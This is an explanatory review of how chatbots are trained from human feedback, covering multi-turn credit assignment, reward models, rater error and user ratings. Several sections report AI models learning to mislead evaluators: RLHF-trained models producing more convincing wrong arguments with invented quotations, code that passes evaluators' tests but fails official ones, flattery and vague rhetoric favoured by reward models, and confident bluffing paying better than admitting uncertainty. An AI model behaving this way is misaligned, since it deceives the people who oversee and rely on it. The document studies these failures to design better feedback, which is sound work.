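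In the car-dealer experiment, a model playing a dealer tried to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible, and its reward was based on the sale price. The experiment had no single-turn baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward scored 58.4. MTPO, which learned from preferences calculated from the prices, scored 57.1, a small but measurable loss. When MTPO and RLHF both learned from a stored set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2. Comparisons of complete conversations can therefore be nearly as useful for training as the prices behind them, at least when the comparisons follow the prices closely.

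Shani and colleagues did not use human raters to test the claim that whole-conversation feedback is better. A language model supplied the tutoring preferences, and the largest policy had only 3 billion parameters. They call the work a proof of concept and say the goal in the tutoring test was to match Gemini's preferences. The same model, asked the same question, also judged the final comparison, which favours a teacher trained on that question. People may find it harder to tell whole conversations apart, as Finch and colleagues' readers did.

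### Histories written by an older model

Training on stored conversations treats everything before the last reply as fixed. Suppose an older model correctly calculated the loan payment as 304.22 euros, and the new model learns to write the next reply by building budgets on that figure. In use, the new model also writes the earlier replies. If it miscalculates the payment as 327.78 euros, it has to continue from a situation that training didn't cover. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift.

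*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes REFUEL, which removes the mismatch by having the current policy write the whole history. The policy first completes a conversation with a simulated user. The program then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write a second reply, and continues the conversation from there to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations. The two are identical before the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies.

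This also fills the gap left by turn-by-turn rating, where the conversation never continues from the rejected reply. REFUEL needs no separate value model, because it trains the policy directly with the loss

((1/η) × [ln(π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)) − ln(π(b | h) / π_old(b | h))] − [R(A) − R(B)])²

where a and b are the two replies, and A and B are the complete conversations that followed them. Suppose the conversation that began with a question scores 4.5, the one that began with a guess scores 1.5, and η is 0.2. The loss is zero when the odds of asking rather than guessing have grown by a factor of e^(0.2 × 3), or 1.82. A single pair can mislead, because the second conversation may have gone badly for reasons unrelated to the guess, but these accidents average out over many pairs.

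Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conversations of up to five turns. A larger Llama model played the user, an existing reward model scored the conversations, and GPT-4 compared the trained model with the original on 500 test prompts. The researchers also tested simpler versions with the same kind of loss, which lets readers separate the effects of REFUEL's two changes.

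| Who wrote the history | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored conversations | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change alone raised the average by about 2.7 points, and together they raised it by 5.1. With 500 prompts, the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the separate gains are uncertain. The pattern across turns is more convincing. The model trained on the last turns of stored conversations started well but fell behind the untrained model by turn 5, as expected from the mismatch. REFUEL gained less than that model at the first turn but did better later.

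The paper's abstract also claims that the small REFUEL model outperforms the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on long conversations. It led only at turns 4 and 5, by 4.2 and 3.2 points, and these leads may be noise. Over all five turns, the larger model led, 61.2% to 56.6%.

In a second test, the user's questions came from stored conversations, so they didn't change in response to the model's replies. REFUEL beat the untrained model in 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's data, and the best alternative beat it in 80.2%. On a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. A different method got the highest reward model score on those tasks but won only 70.4% of comparisons, which shows that scoring whole conversations doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

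### Combining turn and conversation signals

Several methods from 2026 use both kinds of feedback. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a model that plays users, and lets credit vary from turn to turn while keeping its average equal to the conversation's credit. The careful rater scored the loan replies 3, 1, 2 and 5, a mean of 2.75. If the conversations in the group average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, equal credit gives every reply −0.5. The new method gives them 0, −4, −2 and +4, which also average −0.5. It correctly gives the least credit to the reply with the wrong payment, but it gives the most to the polite closing and none to the question. Dividing credit by turn ratings works only as well as those ratings capture a reply's later effects.

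*TAMTRL* (2026), a method for answering questions about long documents, gives each turn its own reward if the final answer is right and gives every turn zero if it is wrong. This avoids rewarding a model for steps that look good but lead to a wrong answer. In the loan conversation, it would give no reward for the wrong payment, but also none for the question.

#### Emotional support

In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train chatbots to support simulated users in distress. An AI judge scores each reply on how well it meets three needs: feeling understood, feeling cared for and getting help to move forward. The program adds up these scores to track how far the user still is from having all three needs met. The reward for a reply is the amount by which this distance falls:

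rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

If the distance falls from 5 to 3, the reward is 2. Rewarding the change in distance instead of the distance keeps a good reply to a very upset user from scoring lower than a poor reply to a calm one. If later rewards aren't discounted, the rewards add up to the total fall in distance, so a chatbot gains nothing by upsetting users and then comforting them.

MICA calculates two kinds of credit from these rewards. The immediate credit compares a reply's own reward with those of all replies in a group of four conversations. The future credit compares the return from that turn onward, with a discount of 0.95, with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations. That comparison is needed because returns change systematically as a conversation goes on. The final credit is a weighted average of the two:

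A = α × A_future + (1 − α) × A_immediate

On EMPA, a test with 30 simulated users, MICA raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.7 to 58.2. GRPO, which added up the same rewards into one total per conversation, raised it to 28.2. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 with GRPO and 84.2 with MICA. Because the rewards were the same, the difference between the methods comes from how they assigned credit.

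The evidence for the weights is weaker. With equal weights on immediate and future credit, the smaller model successfully helped an average of 9.0 of the 30 users over five runs. It helped 8.0 with immediate credit alone and 8.4 with future credit alone, but the runs with immediate credit alone varied by 2.55 users. In a separate set of three runs, the averages were 8.7, 6.0 and 6.7, respectively. Equal weights did best both times, but the size of the benefit is unclear. More weight on future credit also made conversations longer, from about 27 turns to 32.

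No people rated these conversations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the AI judge used in training with two others and found that the final scores changed by at most 2.7 points. That shows some robustness, though the judges could all be wrong in the same way about what comforts people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on every turn is hard to get outside a simulation. *EIBench* (2026) similarly uses the change in a simulated user's mood after each reply for training, but only the final state for evaluation.

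#### Selling by phone

The second case is a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) reward each turn according to written rules, which discourage repetition and stock phrases and favour replies of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words). At the end of the conversation, a language model checks whether the customer intends to buy, and the agent loses points for false promises or prohibited terms. The agent trains with simulated customers based on real sales conversations.

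Adding turn credits to conversation credits can leave the kind that varies less with little influence. Suppose turn credits have a standard deviation of 0.5 and conversation credits one of 5. If we add them and divide by the standard deviation of the sum, the turn part has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The method, called dual-horizon credit assignment, divides each kind by its own standard deviation before adding them, so both have the same influence.

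| Training | Purchase rate | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.44% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| Without separate scaling | 24.13% | 64.1 | 1.7% |
| Single-turn training only | 21.64% | 60.1 | 41.8% |

The full method also beat GRPO, which reached a purchase rate of 22.88%. But separate scaling, the paper's stated core idea, added only 0.31 points, and the agent repeated itself slightly less without it. Practising whole conversations made a much bigger difference. The paper also gives conflicting explanations for the scaling. Its theory is that the sales reward will overwhelm the turn rewards, but its discussion of the results says steady turn rewards dilute the sales reward.

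Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real purchase rates across 50 combinations of products and customers. This shows that the simulator can predict which combinations are more likely to lead to a purchase, but not that an agent trained to persuade simulated customers will persuade real ones equally well. The reward also reflects the company's goal, and a customer who was talked into buying might have given the conversation a low score.

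A developer with human ratings could correct for differences between raters, then use the same scaling to give turn ratings and whole-dialogue scores equal influence. Equal influence is only a starting point, because scaling up a weak signal also scales up its noise.

### Reward models for several turns

REFUEL and similar methods need a reward model that can judge complete conversations. But as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC*, common preference datasets contain mostly single exchanges, or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply. Training on such data doesn't teach a reward model to weigh an early mistake against a good ending.

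They therefore generated pairs that differ over several turns. The program cuts a stored conversation at a random point, and Gemini continues it twice, playing both the user and the assistant. In one branch, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it makes up a slightly different request at each turn and answers that instead, so its replies read well but miss what the user wanted. Because the better conversation is known in advance, nobody has to label it.

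Li and colleagues trained one reward model on about 73,000 existing pairs and another on those pairs plus 31,000 new ones. Each model then picked a chatbot's replies over three turns, choosing the best of two, four or eight each time. Gemini preferred the conversations guided by the second model, generally by a wider margin when there were more replies to choose from. The extra pairs also raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, from 85.7 to 87.2.

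Gemini wrote the new pairs and judged the resulting conversations, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice an improvement. The artificial conversations also contain only one kind of fault, repeated at every turn, so a reward model could learn to detect replies that don't address the request and still miss a single wrong payment that spoils an otherwise helpful conversation. A developer who can collect some human comparisons of whole conversations should include pairs that diverge early and differ in only one important reply.

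### What mathematics can and can't teach

Researchers faced a similar choice when they trained models to solve maths problems. They could reward only a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or have people label every step (process supervision). In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that both methods produced similar numbers of correct answers on school problems, but feedback on steps reduced faulty reasoning. In 2023, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues reported that a reward model trained on human step labels was clearly better at picking correct solutions to harder problems than one trained on final answers.

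Step labels are expensive, so later work looked for ways to produce them automatically. One method estimates a step's value by continuing the solution from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Research has since extended to tool use and conversations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) is a survey of 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models, which assign credit at levels ranging from single tokens to whole turns and teams of models.

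The maths results support turn labels only where a turn resembles a step in a proof. A rater can check the loan payment on its own, and a program can check whether later replies repeat it. The value of a clarifying question, by contrast, depends on what the user says next. A conversation may also have no agreed right answer at the end, so when it is continued 20 times, a judge can only give an opinion of each result rather than check it.

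### When to buy turn labels

Turn labels are worth collecting for faults that a rater can spot immediately. They're also safer when the developer has few conversations or no realistic simulated user. Raters should see the rest of the conversation before they score questions, suggestions and other replies whose benefits appear later. They can then judge whether the reply helped, although knowing how the conversation ended may bias their scores.

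Inferring each turn's credit from an overall score makes more sense when the developer can collect many conversations with the current policy and cares mainly about the result. At the speeds Finch and colleagues measured, raters with 100 hours could rate every reply in about 300 conversations or give one overall score to each of 2,140. By the earlier calculation, 2,140 scores are enough to detect a half-star effect of any habit that appears in at least 4% of conversations, provided the conversations are otherwise comparable. Developers still need raters to label rare but serious mistakes directly.

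Many projects will need both overall scores and turn labels. A developer could collect overall scores for all conversations and have raters label every turn in a random sample of perhaps 100. If the credit inferred from the overall scores is positive for replies that these raters marked as wrong, the developer should correct the scores or the reward model before training further.

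## Keeping raters from rewarding fluent but wrong answers

All of these training methods work better if raters notice when an answer is wrong. Often they don't, because checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. A rater can read the 327.78-euro reply in ten seconds. To check it, the rater has to suspect an error, find a loan calculator and enter three numbers. A rater who earns a fixed sum per item has little reason to do this and may instead judge the answer by its confidence, length and polish.

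Judging an answer by how confidently it is written often works, because people who know a subject tend to write about it confidently. When this shortcut fails, the rater accepts a wrong answer as right (a false positive). Adding more raters who use the same shortcut doesn't help, because they make the same mistakes, and voting can even make things worse. If each rater has a 30% chance of spotting an error, one rater accepts the wrong answer 70% of the time, while a majority of five raters judging independently accepts it 84% of the time.

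In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much voting helps. They had 475 people use online research to check 1,918 sentences from the Gemini model's replies. Single ratings matched the verdicts of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time, and majority votes matched them 80.6%. With about five ratings per sentence, the majority would have been right roughly 90% of the time if the raters' mistakes had been independent, so many raters must have got the same sentences wrong.

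### Confident replies hide their errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts, most of them by chatbots, from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

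That result depends on which errors the crowdworkers noticed, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They told chatbots to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, had crowdworkers check the replies, and checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of replies in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
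| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative replies contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Assuming all their marks were correct, they caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious replies and 9% in authoritative ones. The researchers may have been stricter in general. They could also see each reply's tone and knew what they were testing, so they may have looked harder for errors in the authoritative replies. But that bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

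The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair of replies, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error.

A bad overall impression also affected how crowdworkers judged the facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a reply to a different request. The mismatch didn't make the reply's facts less accurate, but crowdworkers marked it as factually wrong more often. The effect could also work in reverse, so a friendly tone and neat layout could make the arithmetic in the loan reply seem more trustworthy.

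### Training against raters who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the passage. Reading the whole passage in that time would require a speed of over 1,200 words a minute. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

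The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they imitated how their evaluators worked. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

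Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| **Evaluators' error rate** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
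| **False-positive rate** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model wasn't facing harder ones. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking its answers. On question answering they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

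Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

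Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, given only for the right answer or a program that passed every official test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the flawed reward. The question-answering model's explanations were often unconvincing, because the reward ignored them, and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". On programming, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the program worked. These results suggest that the flawed reward was the main reason evaluators approved more wrong answers.

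### A dispute over the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that the reward in the question-answering task was more flawed than usual. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

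They reran the version with Arena votes using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages mattered.

In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers say many companies shorten long texts during training. The researchers withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

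Whether that was a bug or a design choice, the original result is poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when feedback contains almost no information about truth. A rater who never checks the loan payment gives that kind of feedback. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task. Training for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

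*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. Evaluators gave the top score of 5 to more than 80% of replies after RLHF, a large increase, but the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Reward models exaggerate raters' shortcuts

Reward models can rely on style more than the people who trained them do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote replies to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models.

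People mildly disliked these features, whose presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices, but a strong reward model's choices clearly favoured them, with an average correlation of +0.36. Across all tests, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for vagueness and jargon, reward models' choices did so more than half the time.

Reward models likely learn to favor certain styles partly because style and quality are mixed together in the training data. When only one of two replies used a list, raters chose the reply with the list 65.5% of the time. Some of those replies were probably better for other reasons, but a reward model can learn to reward the list itself.

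Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with extra training pairs. They took a rejected reply, made it vaguer or added one of the other features, and labelled it worse than the chosen reply. This reduced conflicts with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. Conflicts over vagueness fell by 22.8 points. However, conflicts over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and those over lists from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the correction went too far.

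*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to push optimisation towards another. It cites research in which two methods of reducing length bias also made reward models less accurate and more than doubled their failures on requests where people preferred the longer reply. These corrections target style, so they wouldn't help a reward model recognise that a short, plain reply gives the wrong loan payment.

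### Whether the format changes the risk

Earlier evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues thought that raters gave accuracy more weight in comparisons, though one of their own examples showed the opposite. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that showing replies side by side makes length more noticeable. A comparison can alert a rater to the loan error only if the two replies give different figures. If both come from the same model and contain the same mistake, seeing them agree may reassure the rater.

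How much text raters judge at once could also matter. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences because reliable verdicts were easier to get on those than on whole replies. A rater scoring a whole dialogue also has more chances to be swayed by something other than correctness. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which eight people compared final answers from pairs of conversations, with the source material available. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched an AI judge's correctness score 41 times, or 72%. The AI judge could be wrong too, but the other 16 choices suggest that seeing the source doesn't guarantee a preference for the more accurate answer.

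None of these studies directly compares how often raters accept the same wrong answers when using stars, comparisons, turn ratings or whole-dialogue scores. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether an answer was correct, and they suggest testing more detailed feedback. A developer could compare the formats by planting the same errors in conversations and assigning raters to formats at random. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two formats would take about 390 independent judgements of wrong answers per format.

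### What a missed error is worth

Suppose a share f of raters accept the 327.78-euro reply and give it 5 stars, while the rest notice the error and give it 1. Its average reward is

5f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 + 4f

| False-positive rate | Average reward for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 41% | 2.6 |
| 65% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 4.6 |

The effect on training depends on what else the model could have written. A correct reply that earns 4.8 stars beats the wrong one in every row. But a model that can't do the calculation may only be able to produce a confident guess or a reply saying it isn't sure. If raters give the unsure reply 3 stars, a wrong guess earns more on average once more than half of them miss the error. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the false-positive rate was 41% before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. Training would favour the unsure reply at the first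 rate but the guess at the second. The problem can therefore get worse with each round, since more convincing errors fool more raters and earn more reward.

Developers can make bluffing less profitable by rewarding honest admissions more generously or by reducing f. The remedies below aim at the second.

### Asking about correctness

The easiest change is to ask raters whether the answer is correct before asking for an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who had just checked a reply for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other crowdworkers' scores did. Some of this effect may come from raters wanting their overall score to be consistent with their error check, and the check links the score only to errors that raters notice.

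Checking for a full list of errors roughly doubled the cost, from 30 to 60 pence per pair. Asking only one question should cost less, but only if raters answer it without checking, and the question is meant to make them check. For the loan, the form could ask raters to enter the payment they calculated themselves. That takes a minute or two with a calculator, and the developer can see immediately who did the calculation. If a rater's figure differs from the AI's, the developer can cap the overall score at 1 star so that a pleasant tone can't make up for the error.

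Raters also need a way to say they can't check an answer. Suppose 10 of 100 raters do the loan calculation and the other 90 accept the wrong figure, for a false-positive rate of 90% and an average reward of 4.6. If 60 of those 90 chose "unable to check" and the developer excluded those responses, 30 of the remaining 40 raters would still accept the error, so the rate would fall only to 75% and the reward to 4.0. The abstentions are more useful for showing which replies need an expert. If the developer just deletes them, the training data loses the hardest questions.

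There is little evidence that letting raters say they are unsure helps. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as a mistake, so their results don't show how much it could help. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could say they were unsure, and did so when an argument was weak. But after training had made the arguments more convincing, more evaluators accepted wrong answers to the reading questions with full confidence. Raters may not use the option when they most need it, because a fluent answer makes them feel they have understood. Pay also affects how often they use it, so a rater who honestly abstains shouldn't earn less than one who guesses.

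### Sources, tools and AI critiques

Giving raters evidence makes checking faster. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had people check details that an AI system had extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more wrong answers.

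The prompt had told the AI system to justify each answer, so the explanations were one-sided. Asking it to critique the answer might work better. But Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only its search results and quotations avoided this. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who checked facts with AI help overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful part, whether the AI system's advice was right or wrong.

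Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the fact-checking between people and an AI system. The AI system was right on 87.7% of sentences overall but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. People without help got 71.3% of those 280 right. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. People then checked only about 15% of the sentences. Without help they averaged 25 ratings an hour, so a person would need about 24 minutes to check a reply with ten factual sentences.

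But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A developer who uses such a tool should keep comparing raters with and without it.

For the loan, providing a link to a calculator takes almost no effort. A web search is riskier, because some lenders quote a flat rate, which is charged on the original sum for the whole term, and a page about such loans would appear to confirm 327.78 euros. An AI critic may make the same mistake as the chatbot, especially if both come from the same model. Jain and colleagues mention an earlier critic, CriticGPT, which found flaws better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. As a safeguard, raters can record a verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision reduced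 over-reliance.

### Experts and planted errors

Experts can check some answers faster and know where mistakes usually occur. Hosking and colleagues' comparison shows how much careful checking can find, but its "experts" were the researchers themselves, so it doesn't separate knowledge from effort. Experts also need enough time to check. Wen and colleagues' programmers accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, and the lawyers in the earlier study seem to have skimmed. At $125 an hour, ten minutes of a lawyer's time costs about $21, so it is best to use experts for answers that other raters couldn't check, or for errors with serious consequences. A loan adviser would spot the flat-rate mistake quickly but shouldn't have to judge the polite closing.

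To measure how often each rater misses a mistake, the developer can take replies with known answers, put a plausible error in some of them and mix them into the normal work. Irons and colleagues asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the format and level of detail of the correct ones. In the loan example, the two versions could differ only in the payment, 304.22 or 327.78 euros. If a rater accepts 20 of 50 planted errors, the false-positive rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Judging 50 such items takes two hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters. The developer also has to include correct replies, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

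Planted errors work less well if they are easier to spot than the model's own. Wen and colleagues gave 45 candidates ten practice arguments, dropped those who were very inaccurate or simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. Those 35 still judged much less accurately once the model had been trained. New planted errors should therefore come from wrong answers by the current policy that earlier raters accepted. Raters may also become more suspicious if planted errors are much more common than real ones, which would make them seem better at catching errors than they are.

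### Waiting for the consequences

Some errors become obvious when a person acts on the answer. If the borrower rates the conversation again after getting a bank's offer of 304.22 euros, they can see that the chatbot was wrong. This check takes the rater almost no effort, but it takes days or weeks, many people won't respond, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. None of the studies above tests whether delayed ratings reduce false positives.

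The consequences of a wrong answer can also mislead raters. A borrower who expected to pay 327.78 euros a month would find that the loan cost 23.56 euros a month less, and might be pleased with the conversation. Another might decide that 327.78 euros was too much and not ask a bank, so they would never learn that the figure was wrong.

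## Using stars, thumbs and other feedback from ordinary users

Feedback from ordinary users costs almost nothing, and it comes from people who needed an answer. A borrower who gives a thumbs-up to a conversation about a loan may be about to sign a contract, while a paid rater often judges the answer to somebody else's question. But the developer can't control who gives feedback or how they judge. Users decide what three stars mean, and they normally see only one reply, so they have nothing to compare it with. Standardising each user's scores would take several ratings from that user, and most people never give that many.

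Most replies get no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), reports that users of the company's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often gave one to end a chat warmly. To train a reward model, Han and colleagues labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A reply could therefore get a 0 because it was bad, because the user was in a hurry, or because the user never uses the button.

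### How selective response distorts an average

Suppose 1,000 people use an old model and another 1,000 use a new one. Delighted users would give 5 stars, contented users 4 and annoyed users 1, but only 10% of delighted users, 2% of contented users and 5% of annoyed users leave a rating.

| | Old model: users | Old model: ratings | New model: users | New model: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted (5 stars) | 300 | 30 | 100 | 10 |
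| Contented (4 stars) | 400 | 8 | 700 | 14 |
| Annoyed (1 star) | 300 | 15 | 200 | 10 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.41 |

The new model is better on average and annoys fewer people, but its recorded rating is 0.31 stars lower. This is because more of its users are contented, and contented users rarely leave ratings. Collecting ratings from more users wouldn't remove this bias.

If the developer knew the response rates, it could correct the averages by counting each delighted user's rating 10 times, each contented user's 50 times and each annoyed user's 20 times. But it can't calculate those rates without knowing the opinions of people who didn't respond. To estimate the rates, the developer has to get ratings from nearly everyone in a random sample of users and compare them with the voluntary ratings.

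### Shoppers' stars and shoppers' searches

eBay translated English product titles into Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations. Hovering over a title showed the original and five stars, with an instruction to rate the translation but no explanation of the scale. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles this way. Half of the titles had a five-star rating.

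The researchers asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of the translations again. The annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.12, so the task was hard even for people with instructions. Three more annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42.3%. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

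Training on the stars did not improve the translations. The starting system scored 28.4 BLEU, and using the stars as rewards gave 28.2, the same score as training on ratings shuffled at random among the translations. Training with a reward model learned from the stars raised the predicted reward but did not improve the translations, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

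Kreutzer and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Product titles are hard to judge because many are just strings of keywords, which makes the ratings unreliable. Shoppers may also have rated something other than the title, such as the photo, the product or a late delivery, or given false ratings on purpose. The star format alone doesn't explain the failure, since stars did improve a system in the later study with students.

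Search behaviour gave a more useful signal. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, searched for products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers assumed that a good translation of it would contain the words in the query. Someone who searches for "candado" (padlock) should see that word in the title, not "cerradura", another word for a lock. The researchers therefore rewarded individual words that matched the query. Shoppers had a real reason to type the right words, and they weren't asked for an opinion.

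Training on about 160,000 of these searches raised the score by six points, to 34.5 BLEU. Most of that gain came from training on product titles, which were new to the starting system, rather than from the shoppers' behaviour. Imitating all the older system's translations of the clicked titles gave 34.4. Rewarding matches with the query added only 0.1 BLEU, though it also raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 63% to 68%. The star ratings also added little, since imitating only the five-star translations gave 34.4 and imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.2.

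### Thanks and complaints in the next message

Users also give feedback without pressing a button, for example by writing "that's wrong" or asking the same question again. Liu, Zhang and Choi looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people often test models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations.

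They sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini label many more using a prompt with examples. On the hand-labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback that people had found.

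Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in conversations, and most of it was negative. In WildChat, Liu and colleagues counted feedback in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These counts are high partly because feedback is defined broadly. A request to label the axis of a chart counts as a complaint, although the user may just be taking the next step. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Feedback made up about 83% of the follow-up messages counted, so marking messages at random should have been right more than 61% of the time.

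Praise was a risky signal because, in both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in the Chatbot Arena data were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and users praised the model for complying.

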